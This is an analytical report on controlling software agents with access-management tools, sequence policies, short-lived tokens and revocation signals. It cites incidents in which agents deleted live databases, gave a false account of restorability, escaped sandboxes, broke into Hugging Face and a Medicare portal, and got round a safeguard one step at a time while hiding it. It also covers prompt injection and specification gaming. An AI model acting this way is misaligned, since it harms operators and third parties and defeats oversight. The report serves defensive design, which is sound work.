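# Governing software agents that act at machine speed: limits on sequences of actions

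## How software comes to act for an operator, and how access is approved today

A software agent is a program that takes a task in ordinary language and chooses a series of actions until it finishes the task or gives up. Most current agents rely on a large language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies. An agent's output triggers actions in other systems, such as retrieving database records, sending an email or transferring money. The operator is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that is responsible for the result.

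Organisations mostly control their agents the way they control their staff, by deciding which accounts and systems each one may use. These controls don't stop an agent from doing harm through a series of actions that are each permitted, or from finishing a single harmful action before anyone can respond.

### One task, from instruction to finished actions

Suppose a mail-order company runs an agent that handles delivery complaints. An employee types, "Find out why order 4417 is late and tell the sales team." The software around the language model passes this to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request to look up order 4417 in the order database. This is a tool call, a single request by an agent to an outside system. The surrounding software makes the call with the company's credentials and adds the result to the model's next input. The model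 then requests the customer's record to check the delivery address. Next, it requests an email asking the courier where the parcel is and, after the courier replies, an email to the sales team. The action sequence is the ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, build their whole argument on this fact. The model picks each step in the light of earlier results, so the same agent may take a different route through the same task tomorrow, and the routes they have seen run from a handful of steps to thousands. An engineer can read through a conventional automated workflow before switching it on, because it calls fixed systems in a fixed order. An agent offers no such script to read. (Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three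 authors list only a company, Kyvvu, as their affiliation. What follows from it here rests on logic, which a reader can check.)

Government cyber agencies have raised a similar concern. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may use tools in sequences nobody anticipated and so turn minor errors into major ones.

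### How a person gets powerful access

Identity and access management (IAM) systems establish who or what is making a request and which permissions it holds. Administrators usually grant permissions in bundles called roles, so whoever receives the role of database administrator receives every permission in that bundle. After a person logs in, their software holds a token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a system without logging in again. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving each user only the permissions their authorised tasks require.

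Some component also has to stand between a request and the system it targets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* separates the part that computes the decision from the part that enforces it. For agents, the enforcement point is the component outside the agent that intercepts a tool call and can allow, hold or refuse it. An agent that can write code may be able to bypass a check that runs inside its own code.

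Privileged access management (PAM) adds controls on the accounts that can do the most damage, such as those that reconfigure systems or create other accounts. Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) built several such systems in a NIST laboratory and documented them in *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*. The guide never got past a public draft, and NIST noted in 2022 that it had stopped work on it. It still describes the PAM routine clearly, and US federal guidance draws on it.

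In a slightly expanded version of one of their cases, a new application needs an account on an existing database, and an administrator (a person who uses privileged access by hand) has to create it.

1. The administrator asks for the access. In the service that Microsoft sells for this purpose, she is merely "eligible" for the role until she activates it. She gives a reason and picks a duration up to a set maximum, and the service can also demand a second proof of identity.
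2. Another person approves or refuses. Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours, after which the administrator has to submit a new request. Approvers cannot wave through their own requests, and under the rules in Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* a software identity may not approve at all.
3. The PAM system provides temporary access. It either raises the powers of her own account for a limited time or lends her a shared powerful account, whose password stays in a vault and can change after each use.
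4. She creates the database account. The system logs what she does and can record the screen or her keystrokes.
5. The access expires. Waltermire and colleagues give four hours as an example of a limit.
6. Her manager can later replay the recording to see which commands she used. Separately, the General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), written for US federal agencies, calls for a check at least every 30 days on whether each privileged user still needs the access.

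A session runs from the grant of access to its end, and PAM treats it as one unit for monitoring and review. The approver in step 2 judges a person, a role and a stated reason. He does not see the commands, because the user has not typed them yet. Some PAM systems can limit a session to certain programs, or require a second person to review every change before it takes effect. Usually, though, the organisation leaves everything between approval and expiry to a vetted, trained and accountable person. One consequence, which Waltermire and colleagues acknowledge, is that their design was not intended to stop an authorised user from carrying information out of the organisation, though it would log her access and should raise an alert.

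An agent can follow much the same routine. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), written by an employee of the identity-software company, describes a demonstration in which a security analyst sends an agent to investigate a server. The agent received a token naming both the analyst and itself, then a short-lived certificate, and never held a readable password. Getting from the analyst's browser to a command line on the server took 37 seconds. After some persuasion, the model tried to inspect a part of the server's memory outside its remit, but a rule on the server blocked it.

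Okta concludes that existing privileged access management (PAM) tools suit agents well and that only the identity record needs to change, so that it names both the person and the agent. This is a single demonstration by a vendor of its own product, but it is fair evidence that PAM can give an agent access safely and keep it away from resources it should never use. The rule that blocked the memory inspection was a per-action check, which evaluates one tool call without considering what the agent did before, and some rules cannot be written that way.

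### Two permitted actions, one forbidden result

The complaints agent may read customer records, because it needs addresses. It may also send email, including to couriers outside the company. Both permissions are proper, but the company forbids the agent from reading a customer's record and then emailing it outside the company.

Kaptein and colleagues use nearly the same pair of actions, and they write ordinary access control as a function. For an agent *A* and a proposed action of type *t*:

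violation(*A*, *t*) = 0 if *t* is on the list of actions allowed to *A*, and 1 otherwise.

The agent's earlier steps appear nowhere in it. Now compare two moments. On Monday the agent has read nothing and proposes an email to an outside address. On Tuesday it has just read a customer's record and proposes an email to the same address. The company wants the first email to go and the second to stop. But the function receives identical inputs on both days, so it has to return the same answer. Editing the list only changes which of the two days it gets wrong:

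| Action sequence | List allows reading and email | List allows reading only | Rule about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email outside, no record read | Allows | Refuses the email | Allows |
| Read record, then email a colleague | Allows | Refuses the email | Allows |
| Email outside, then read record | Allows | Refuses the email | Allows |
| Read record, then email outside | Allows | Refuses the email | Refuses the email |

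The last column is a sequence policy, a rule that allows or refuses the next action based on earlier actions. It needs very little memory. For example, the enforcement point sets a flag when the agent reads a customer record, and refuses email to outside addresses while the flag is set. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to work this way, with the system updating a few stored values after each step instead of rereading the whole history.

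Inspecting the email at the enforcement point is sometimes enough, since a filter can recognise an account number. Filtering is much harder if the agent has summarised the record in its own words, because the wording may not show where the information came from. The action sequence still shows that the agent had accessed the record.

A more serious complaint is that the rule is blunt. After opening a customer's record, the agent can no longer ask the courier about a parcel number, even though the question reveals nothing the company wants to protect. This is a false alarm, the blocking or flagging of an action that breaks no rule. Kaptein and colleagues sketch two ways to soften the policy somewhat. One scores an outside message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far, and the other allows the message once a human approval appears in the sequence. The company would still have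 to measure how many false alarms remain and how much useful work they prevent.

The mark also has to follow the data. If the complaints agent reads the record and passes a summary to a second agent that sends the email, the second agent's history won't include reading the record. Kaptein and colleagues therefore give their enforcement system a memory shared across all of an organisation's agents.

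### Mistake, manipulation and unwelcome initiative

The forbidden email can come about in three ways, and the remedies differ.

An agent may misunderstand an instruction. For example, an employee writes "tell the sales team", but the address book also lists an outside marketing firm under that name, and the agent picks the wrong entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call misreading human intent a common risk, particularly when the task is ambiguous. Clearer instructions help prevent such mistakes.

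An attacker can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads as it works, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The language model receives this material as text alongside the operator's instructions, and it may act on both. In one scenario from Kaptein and colleagues, a customer service agent fetches a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. The Australian guidance describes a simpler variant that needs no hidden text, in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has the permissions. Telling an agent to ignore such requests makes it less likely to comply, but does not block a call that the model makes anyway.

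The third possibility is that the agent, without any misunderstanding or attacker, pursues its task by means the operator would refuse. The Australian guidance discusses this as specification gaming and gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a small real case reported by ABC News, in which a user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The complaints agent would do something similar if it sent the courier the customer's entire record because that seemed the quickest way to trace the parcel.

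The three cases look alike at the enforcement point because each involves a valid credential, a permitted type of action and an outside address. A sequence policy can therefore stop the email without anyone working out why the agent proposed it, which is much of its appeal. Such a policy might not have helped at the gym, because removing a stranger from a waiting list is wrong whatever came before it. The useful check there would have covered whose booking the agent was changing and whether anyone could restore it.

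### What "machine speed" means in numbers

An agent acts at machine speed when it completes actions faster than a person can follow them. Suppose a tool call takes two seconds and a careful approver needs one minute to read a request and its context. In that minute, one agent can complete 30 calls, and twenty agents can complete 600. If each call takes ten seconds, one agent can still complete six.

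An enforcement point can hold a call until the approver answers, while the agent that made it waits. The thirty calls are ones that nobody holds, made by other agents or by an agent whose whole session somebody approved at the start. If an agent followed the human routine, under the same assumptions it could make 7,200 calls in a four-hour session. A manager who spent ten seconds on each entry in the log would need 20 hours to read it. In the 24 hours that Microsoft allows an approver to answer, an agent could make 43,200 calls.

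These figures are illustrative, and real agents will differ a good deal. But the mismatch would disappear only if a tool call took about as long as a person takes to read it. An operator who has a person approve every call loses the speed that made the agent worth having, while one who approves only the session makes a single decision before what may be thousands of actions. The evidence therefore has to address what still needs checking after an operator grants access, when to check it, and who or what should do so.

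## Incident reports: agents that caused damage with working credentials

Incident reports record what agents have done with their access. A single interested party usually writes them. The reports on the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 are more useful than most, because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts, and the two accounts contradict each other on points a reader can partly check.

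### A deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and it was using a coding tool called Cursor with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this order of events:

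1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
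4. It sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give a service commands. The token turned out to be valid for every operation there, and Railway's system asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they went too, and the newest other copy that Crane could find was three months old.

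The call took nine seconds. Crane gives no time for the search that came before it.

Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's managers. On Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

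Railway restored all the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, as both men confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, therefore describes as lost some data that came back two days later, though the disruption in between was real.

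The two accounts differ more sharply about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, and that Railway's setup page did not make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because those limits govern where a token works, and Crane also wanted a limit on what it can do. By Abdelwahab's description, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. A token limited to staging could not have deleted it, nor could one that only allowed changes to domains.

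PocketOS lost its database to a single call, so a narrower token would have prevented the loss without any rule about the order of actions. The case is therefore weaker evidence for sequence policies than its fame might suggest. It is still strong evidence about speed, since no person could have read the request and objected in nine seconds.

Cooper told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an old route into the system that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. But another customer had lost a volume around 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation warned. The employee added that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems by hand, so it did not cover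 deletions by programs using the API.

### What the agent's "confession" can establish

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In a reply that Crane calls a confession, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Railway confirms that the deletion was requested, that the token was stored on the user's machine and had account-wide scope, and that the deletion was immediate. The token's intended purpose and the nine-second figure come only from Crane. The agent's reply is the only source for the claims that it believed the volume belonged to staging and that it had checked nothing first. A language model writes such an explanation as it writes any text, by producing a plausible continuation of its context, which by then included the command, the damage and an angry question. The explanation may be correct,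 but it is not a record of what led to the call. Futurism raised the same objection at the time, saying Crane's account was not wholly reliable because it depended on the model's self-diagnosis.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the agent's explanation is true. A warning that named the environment might have stopped the agent if it did mistake a live volume for a test one, but might have done nothing if it invented that explanation. In either case, written instructions failed as a control. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match those in Cursor's published prompt and in his own project, including one against destructive commands the user has not requested.

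An earlier incident shows how wrong an agent's account can be. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data. He tried, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025) he reported that the restoration had worked.

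Replit's response was mostly about permissions, and its chief executive did not propose stricter instructions for the agent. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### A delay in place of a confirmation

Crane wanted services to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway chose a delay, announcing in *Changelog #0288* that a volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as one deleted through the dashboard already did. This is called a soft delete, because the system marks the data as deleted but keeps it for a while.

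The choice is practical because, as Abdelwahab points out, automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out valid requests without further confirmation. Requiring a text message would stall all of these scripts, including the many that delete things for good reasons. A soft delete lets the script continue and gives a person 48 hours to notice a mistake. Crane noticed in minutes, so this window would have spared him the episode.

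This protection is narrow, however. In May 2026 a customer reported accidentally replacing a volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*), and the reply indicated that the grace period covers deleting a volume but not wiping it. Railway's ordinary backups are still stored in the same place, and in August its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway says these backups protect against mistakes in the data, not against deletion of the volume. An agent with a broad token could still do lasting harm if it tried to fix a credential problem by wiping a volume rather than deleting it.

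### Acceptable steps towards an unapproved outcome

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how an internal model behaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. An access token with narrower permissions would not have solved the problem.

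In one case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them, but an automated safeguard blocked the attempt. The model then got around the safeguard through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The safeguard examined actions one at a time and could not connect them. The model disguised what it was doing from the safeguard, but it stated its aim openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

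In the second case, a model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to publish on GitHub, a public site for code. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access. OpenAI writes that earlier models had given up at that point. The company soon closed the post, but by then other entrants had read it and the disclosure could not be undone. Six successive record entries cite the method.

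OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole action sequence as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

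Somebody wrote the rule in the complaints example with one bad combination in mind. OpenAI's staff had no such rule for the route its model took, and could hardly have listed every such route in advance. The monitor instead has to judge what a sequence of actions is leading to, so it can catch combinations that nobody foresaw, but its decisions are harder to predict and check. OpenAI does not explain how the monitor makes these decisions, or whether it pauses a session before a suspect action takes effect or just after.

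To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It published no counts. Some replays may not have tested anything, because the model behaves differently from run to run and OpenAI could not rebuild each situation exactly. The situations came from the same incidents that had shaped the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how well they catch kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen.

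The label "low severity" is also somewhat questionable. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model without good reason explored other machines in use under the same employee's name, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to colleagues. OpenAI reports no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. It also concedes that the first version interrupted people too often, but gives no rate of false alarms.

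### When the operator finds out last

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected a far larger incident to the company's own agents. OpenAI had been testing several models on cybersecurity tasks in sandboxes without internet access. Agents escaped, cooperated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's answers. They exploited security flaws and used credentials that other people had left exposed.

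OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the research organisation Redwood Research. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the inquiry, which limits how independent the findings can be about anything earlier.

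Before the Hugging Face incident, a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

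OpenAI's timeline places the actions against Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

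In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. Its later technical report (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's judgement of its own product after the event, and it covers detecting the attack, not stopping it. The breach is therefore little evidence for or against the new monitor. It does show that tracking each agent's history separately can be too narrow, since these agents worked in separate sandboxes and passed discoveries to one another. Kaptein and colleagues proposed a shared memory for much the same reason.

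A month before, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. The agent used no account or password, so this incident, unlike the one at PocketOS, was not a misuse of valid access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached "both public and non-public files". OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

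Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to show that almost three months passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's warning. The agent entered the portal at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had noted the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity, but OpenAI didn't send a warning until 10 September. It sent the warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The government had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

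### Action time against discovery time

The last three columns below are inferences from the published facts. Nobody has rerun these incidents with different controls.

| Case | How long the harmful actions took | When the operator learned | Damage reversed? | Permission limit? | Sequence policy? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | "Seconds", by the agent's own statement | No exact time published | Yes | Yes, by barring the agent from the live database | Yes, if declaring a freeze had blocked later changes | Yes |
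| PocketOS, April 2026 | Nine seconds | Within ten minutes | Yes, after about two days | Yes, a narrower token | Unnecessary | Yes, 48 hours was ample |
| OpenAI's long-running model, public post | About an hour to leave the sandbox | No exact time published | No, others had used the method | One existed and failed | Possibly, during that hour | Only if the post had waited for review |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No duration published | By 12 August, 54 days later | Partly: the agency shut the portal, but nobody can undo the reading of files | Doubtful, the task required the portal's public pages | Possibly, after repeated refusals | No |
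| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About three days | 19–20 July, nine or ten days after the start | Partly: Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but agents had copied private data | Several existed and failed | OpenAI claims its safeguards would have detected it | No |

A delay helps only if it lasts longer than the operator takes to notice the damage. Railway's 48-hour delay is much longer than the ten minutes Crane took, but OpenAI took so long in the Medicare case that the same delay would have ended 52 days too early. Delay also works better for some kinds of harm than others. A host can keep a deleted database for two days and then restore it, but an operator can't undo the disclosure once a competitor has read a published method. The system would have to hold the post before anyone outside could see it.

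In the three longer OpenAI cases, but in neither deletion, something blocked the agent before the harm occurred. A sandbox prevented the contest entry from going out, and the cybersecurity tests allowed no internet access. In Australia the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent tried other methods, according to Albanese's account in Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). In each case a permission limit worked, and the agent then looked for another way. A fairly crude sequence policy might detect this by counting refusals and handing the task back to a person after, say, the third. It would raise false alarms, because websites and test systems often refuse requests for ordinary reasons. But OpenAI's model spent an hour trying to leave its sandbox, which suggests that even an agent working at machine speed sometimes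 leaves time to intervene, provided something is monitoring it.

### Rates, and harm that never happened

An operator cannot estimate how likely the next incident is from these five alone. The estimate also requires the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, and nobody has published that figure for agents in ordinary companies. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. That is enough to rule out a freak event, but the precautions needed would depend on whether the 44 occurred in a million tasks or a billion. OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions" of runs, but that count cannot be used for ordinary companies because the runs were training and evaluation runs inside one laboratory, some with safeguards switched off on purpose.

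Publicity also distorts the sample. Crane had a large audience and an alarming quotation from a machine, while the Railway customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier got only a reply on a support forum. Databases of incidents inherit this bias and can add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* omits the recovery. Adding up the losses from such entries would overstate the total for these two cases and would not show how many others went unreported.

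Controls that work are even harder to see. When a narrow token makes a deletion fail, the agent receives an error message, and the operator may never look at the log. Okta's blocked memory inspection is known only because Okta was giving a demonstration. Reports of damage therefore come mainly from places where controls were missing, switched off or defeated, so they are weak evidence of whether those controls stop nearly every harmful action elsewhere or hardly any. To find out, operators would need to count harmful attempts as well as control failures, by recording what their enforcement points refuse and checking how many of the refusals were right.

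## Analysis of designs: where identity and privileged access systems assume a person

Anyone can examine the design of an access system without waiting for an accident, because its specification sets out what information it receives and when it makes a decision. The earlier comparison of the Monday and Tuesday emails was one such analysis. This method can prove that a gap exists, but not how often it leads to harm.

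Identity and privileged access systems developed around employees, and their controls work best when six assumptions hold. The user is an identifiable person with a stable role. She works slowly enough for someone to intervene. Her purpose does not change after the approver agrees to it. Her session has a clear start and end, someone can usefully review the recording, and the organisation can repair any damage the review finds. Agents break some of these assumptions completely and others only partly.

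### An identifiable person with a stable role

Roles and periodic access reviews both assume that the user is a person, because they tie an administrator's permissions to her job. If something goes wrong, the person named in the log can explain what she did.

Many agents work under a user's own login, so the log records their actions as the user's. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, and wants it replaced. Other agents share a service account, an account that belongs to software, so the log doesn't show which agent acted. Agents' tasks also vary. A complaints agent may follow up with a courier in the morning and arrange a refund in the afternoon, so an operator who gives it one role has to include permissions for everything it might do.

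An agent may also serve several people at once. In one of South's examples, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group chat. It can read salaries because she can, and it may post them to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. OAuth, the usual framework for giving a program limited access to someone's account, was designed for a program that acts for one person. South found no popular protocol for agents shared by a group.

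### How a token records who acts for whom

Delegation is the standard remedy for impersonation. The agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows whom it is acting for. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program obtains such a token. For the complaints agent it would work like this:

1. The employee logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
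2. The agent sends that token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, together with a token that identifies the agent. It can also name the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs there.
3. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one. This names the employee as the subject and puts the agent in a field called "act", short for actor.
4. The order database receives the new token and can log both names.

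If the complaints agent asks an email agent to write to the courier, a further exchange records the email agent as the current actor and the complaints agent as a prior actor in the same field. An investigator can then trace the email back to the employee.

However, Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the current actor and the token's main contents when deciding whether to allow a request. They describe the prior actors in that chain as "informational only". Lifting this restriction would not help much, because the chain lists who handled the task but not what they did.

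The chain may also be missing, because the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token with both names, and the same standard supports impersonation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format because existing specifications let each type of token represent actors differently. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds the agent's name to another kind of token, along with an optional field for limits on how the agent may operate. Both proposals are individual drafts. An operator could perhaps use Raut's field to write "no outside email after reading a customer record", but the mail system would still need the agent's history to apply the rule.

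### Narrower tokens and workload identity

*Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026) advises that when one agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only part of the first agent's authority. A sub-agent that handles email, for example, would get permission to send messages and nothing else.

With token exchange, the authorisation server issues the narrower token and can apply the operator's policy each time, but this adds a delay. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass the result on without contacting the issuer. This is quicker, but the issuer has no record of the new token, which makes it hard to cancel.

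In token exchange, a single token requested for two services with two permissions carries both permissions at both services. If the complaints agent needs to read from the order database and write to the mail system, it should request a separate token for each. Otherwise it may also be able to write to the order database.

Narrowing each agent's permissions cannot prevent the forbidden email. If one agent may only read customer records and another may only send email, the first can still pass a summary of the records to the second, which can send it. A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong with either.

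Workload identity lets a program prove what it is without a stored password. In SPIFFE, the operator's infrastructure checks a running program, issues it a short-lived certificate and replaces that certificate automatically. Using these certificates instead of stored tokens would leave fewer credentials in files, such as the one the PocketOS agent found. South points out that the approach depends on the operator controlling the infrastructure, so it does not extend easily to outside companies. A certificate also identifies the program without describing its behaviour. The complaints agent would hold the same valid certificate before and after reading a support ticket with planted instructions.

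### Time to step in

Live monitoring works only if a person can cut off access before much has happened. In an example from South, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. Asking the analyst about each call would cause approval fatigue, so operators rely heavily on short-lived credentials, which expire on their own.

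Even a short life is long for an agent. Suppose an agent makes ten calls a second and has just received a five-minute token that nobody can recall. The operator now decides to stop it. Five minutes is 300 seconds, so the agent can make 3,000 more calls. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the general formula:

*V* = *v* × TTL

Here *v* is the number of operations per second, TTL ("time to live") is the token's lifetime, and *V* is the number of unauthorised operations before the token expires. The result is a worst case because it assumes the decision comes just after the token was issued. If the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life, the average is half that, or 1,500 calls.

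The call rates below are illustrative. The slower one is the two-second call used earlier.

| Delay before access ends | Origin of the delay | Calls at ten a second | Calls at one every two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Sample token in Jones and colleagues | 600 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | Chosen for illustration | 3,000 | 150 |
| 15 minutes | Longest delay Microsoft mentions for a signal that ends access | 9,000 | 450 |
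| 1 hour | Microsoft's default token lifetime | 36,000 | 1,800 |
| 28 hours | Microsoft's longest token lifetime, if no such signal arrives | 1,008,000 | 50,400 |

The calculation depends on the token being irrevocable. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains why anyone would accept such a token. A service that can verify a token by itself saves time by not contacting the issuer, but it cannot detect that the issuer has cancelled the token. If the service checks with the issuer on every call, cancellation takes effect at the next call, but every call is slower. A five-minute token is a compromise, because the agent has to return to the issuer only once every five minutes.

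An operator that routes every call through its own enforcement point can avoid most of this delay, because the enforcement point can refuse calls immediately, even while the token is still valid. The 3,000 calls are a danger when the agent can reach the service directly or when someone has copied the token and is using it elsewhere.

Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. Developers may also skip the precaution. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found a protocol whose guidelines recommend short-lived tokens but leave enforcement optional. The paper warns that if tokens last for hours, someone could replay an agent's request and book the same hotel repeatedly.

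South suggests limiting credentials by number of operations as well as by time. An agent with a credential for 50 operations can perform at most 50 after the decision to stop it, however fast it works. This does not limit the damage each operation can do, as when PocketOS lost its database to a single operation.

### Signals that access should end

Continuous access evaluation can end access before a token expires. The system that issued the token sends a message to the services that accept it, and they stop honouring the token. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines these messages so that different companies' products can exchange them.

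Such signals can greatly shorten the delay. Microsoft says that in Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, the deletion of a user's account may go undetected for up to an hour without them. With them, Microsoft aims to respond in near real time, though it warns that some responses take 15 minutes.

Continuous access evaluation offers much less support for software identities than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this support covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to its customers' Microsoft 365 data. It excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages for the customer. Three events trigger it: someone disables the identity, someone deletes it, or Microsoft's detection system rates it high risk.

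Microsoft also extends token lifetimes to up to 28 hours in sessions that use these signals, reasoning that events, rather than elapsed time, should end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that the longer lifetime is not necessarily good. If the signal fails to arrive, or nobody notices a reason to send one, the token stays valid far longer than an ordinary one.

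Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define eight types of message, which cover sessions starting, appearing and ending, and changes to credentials, token contents, login strength, device condition and risk level. None reports that an agent has read a customer's record and is about to send an email. A separate monitor that detected this combination could use the risk message to mark the session as high risk, but the receiving service would have to support that message. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for compatible products, includes use cases for ended sessions, changed credentials and device condition, but not for risk.

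### A purpose fixed when access is approved

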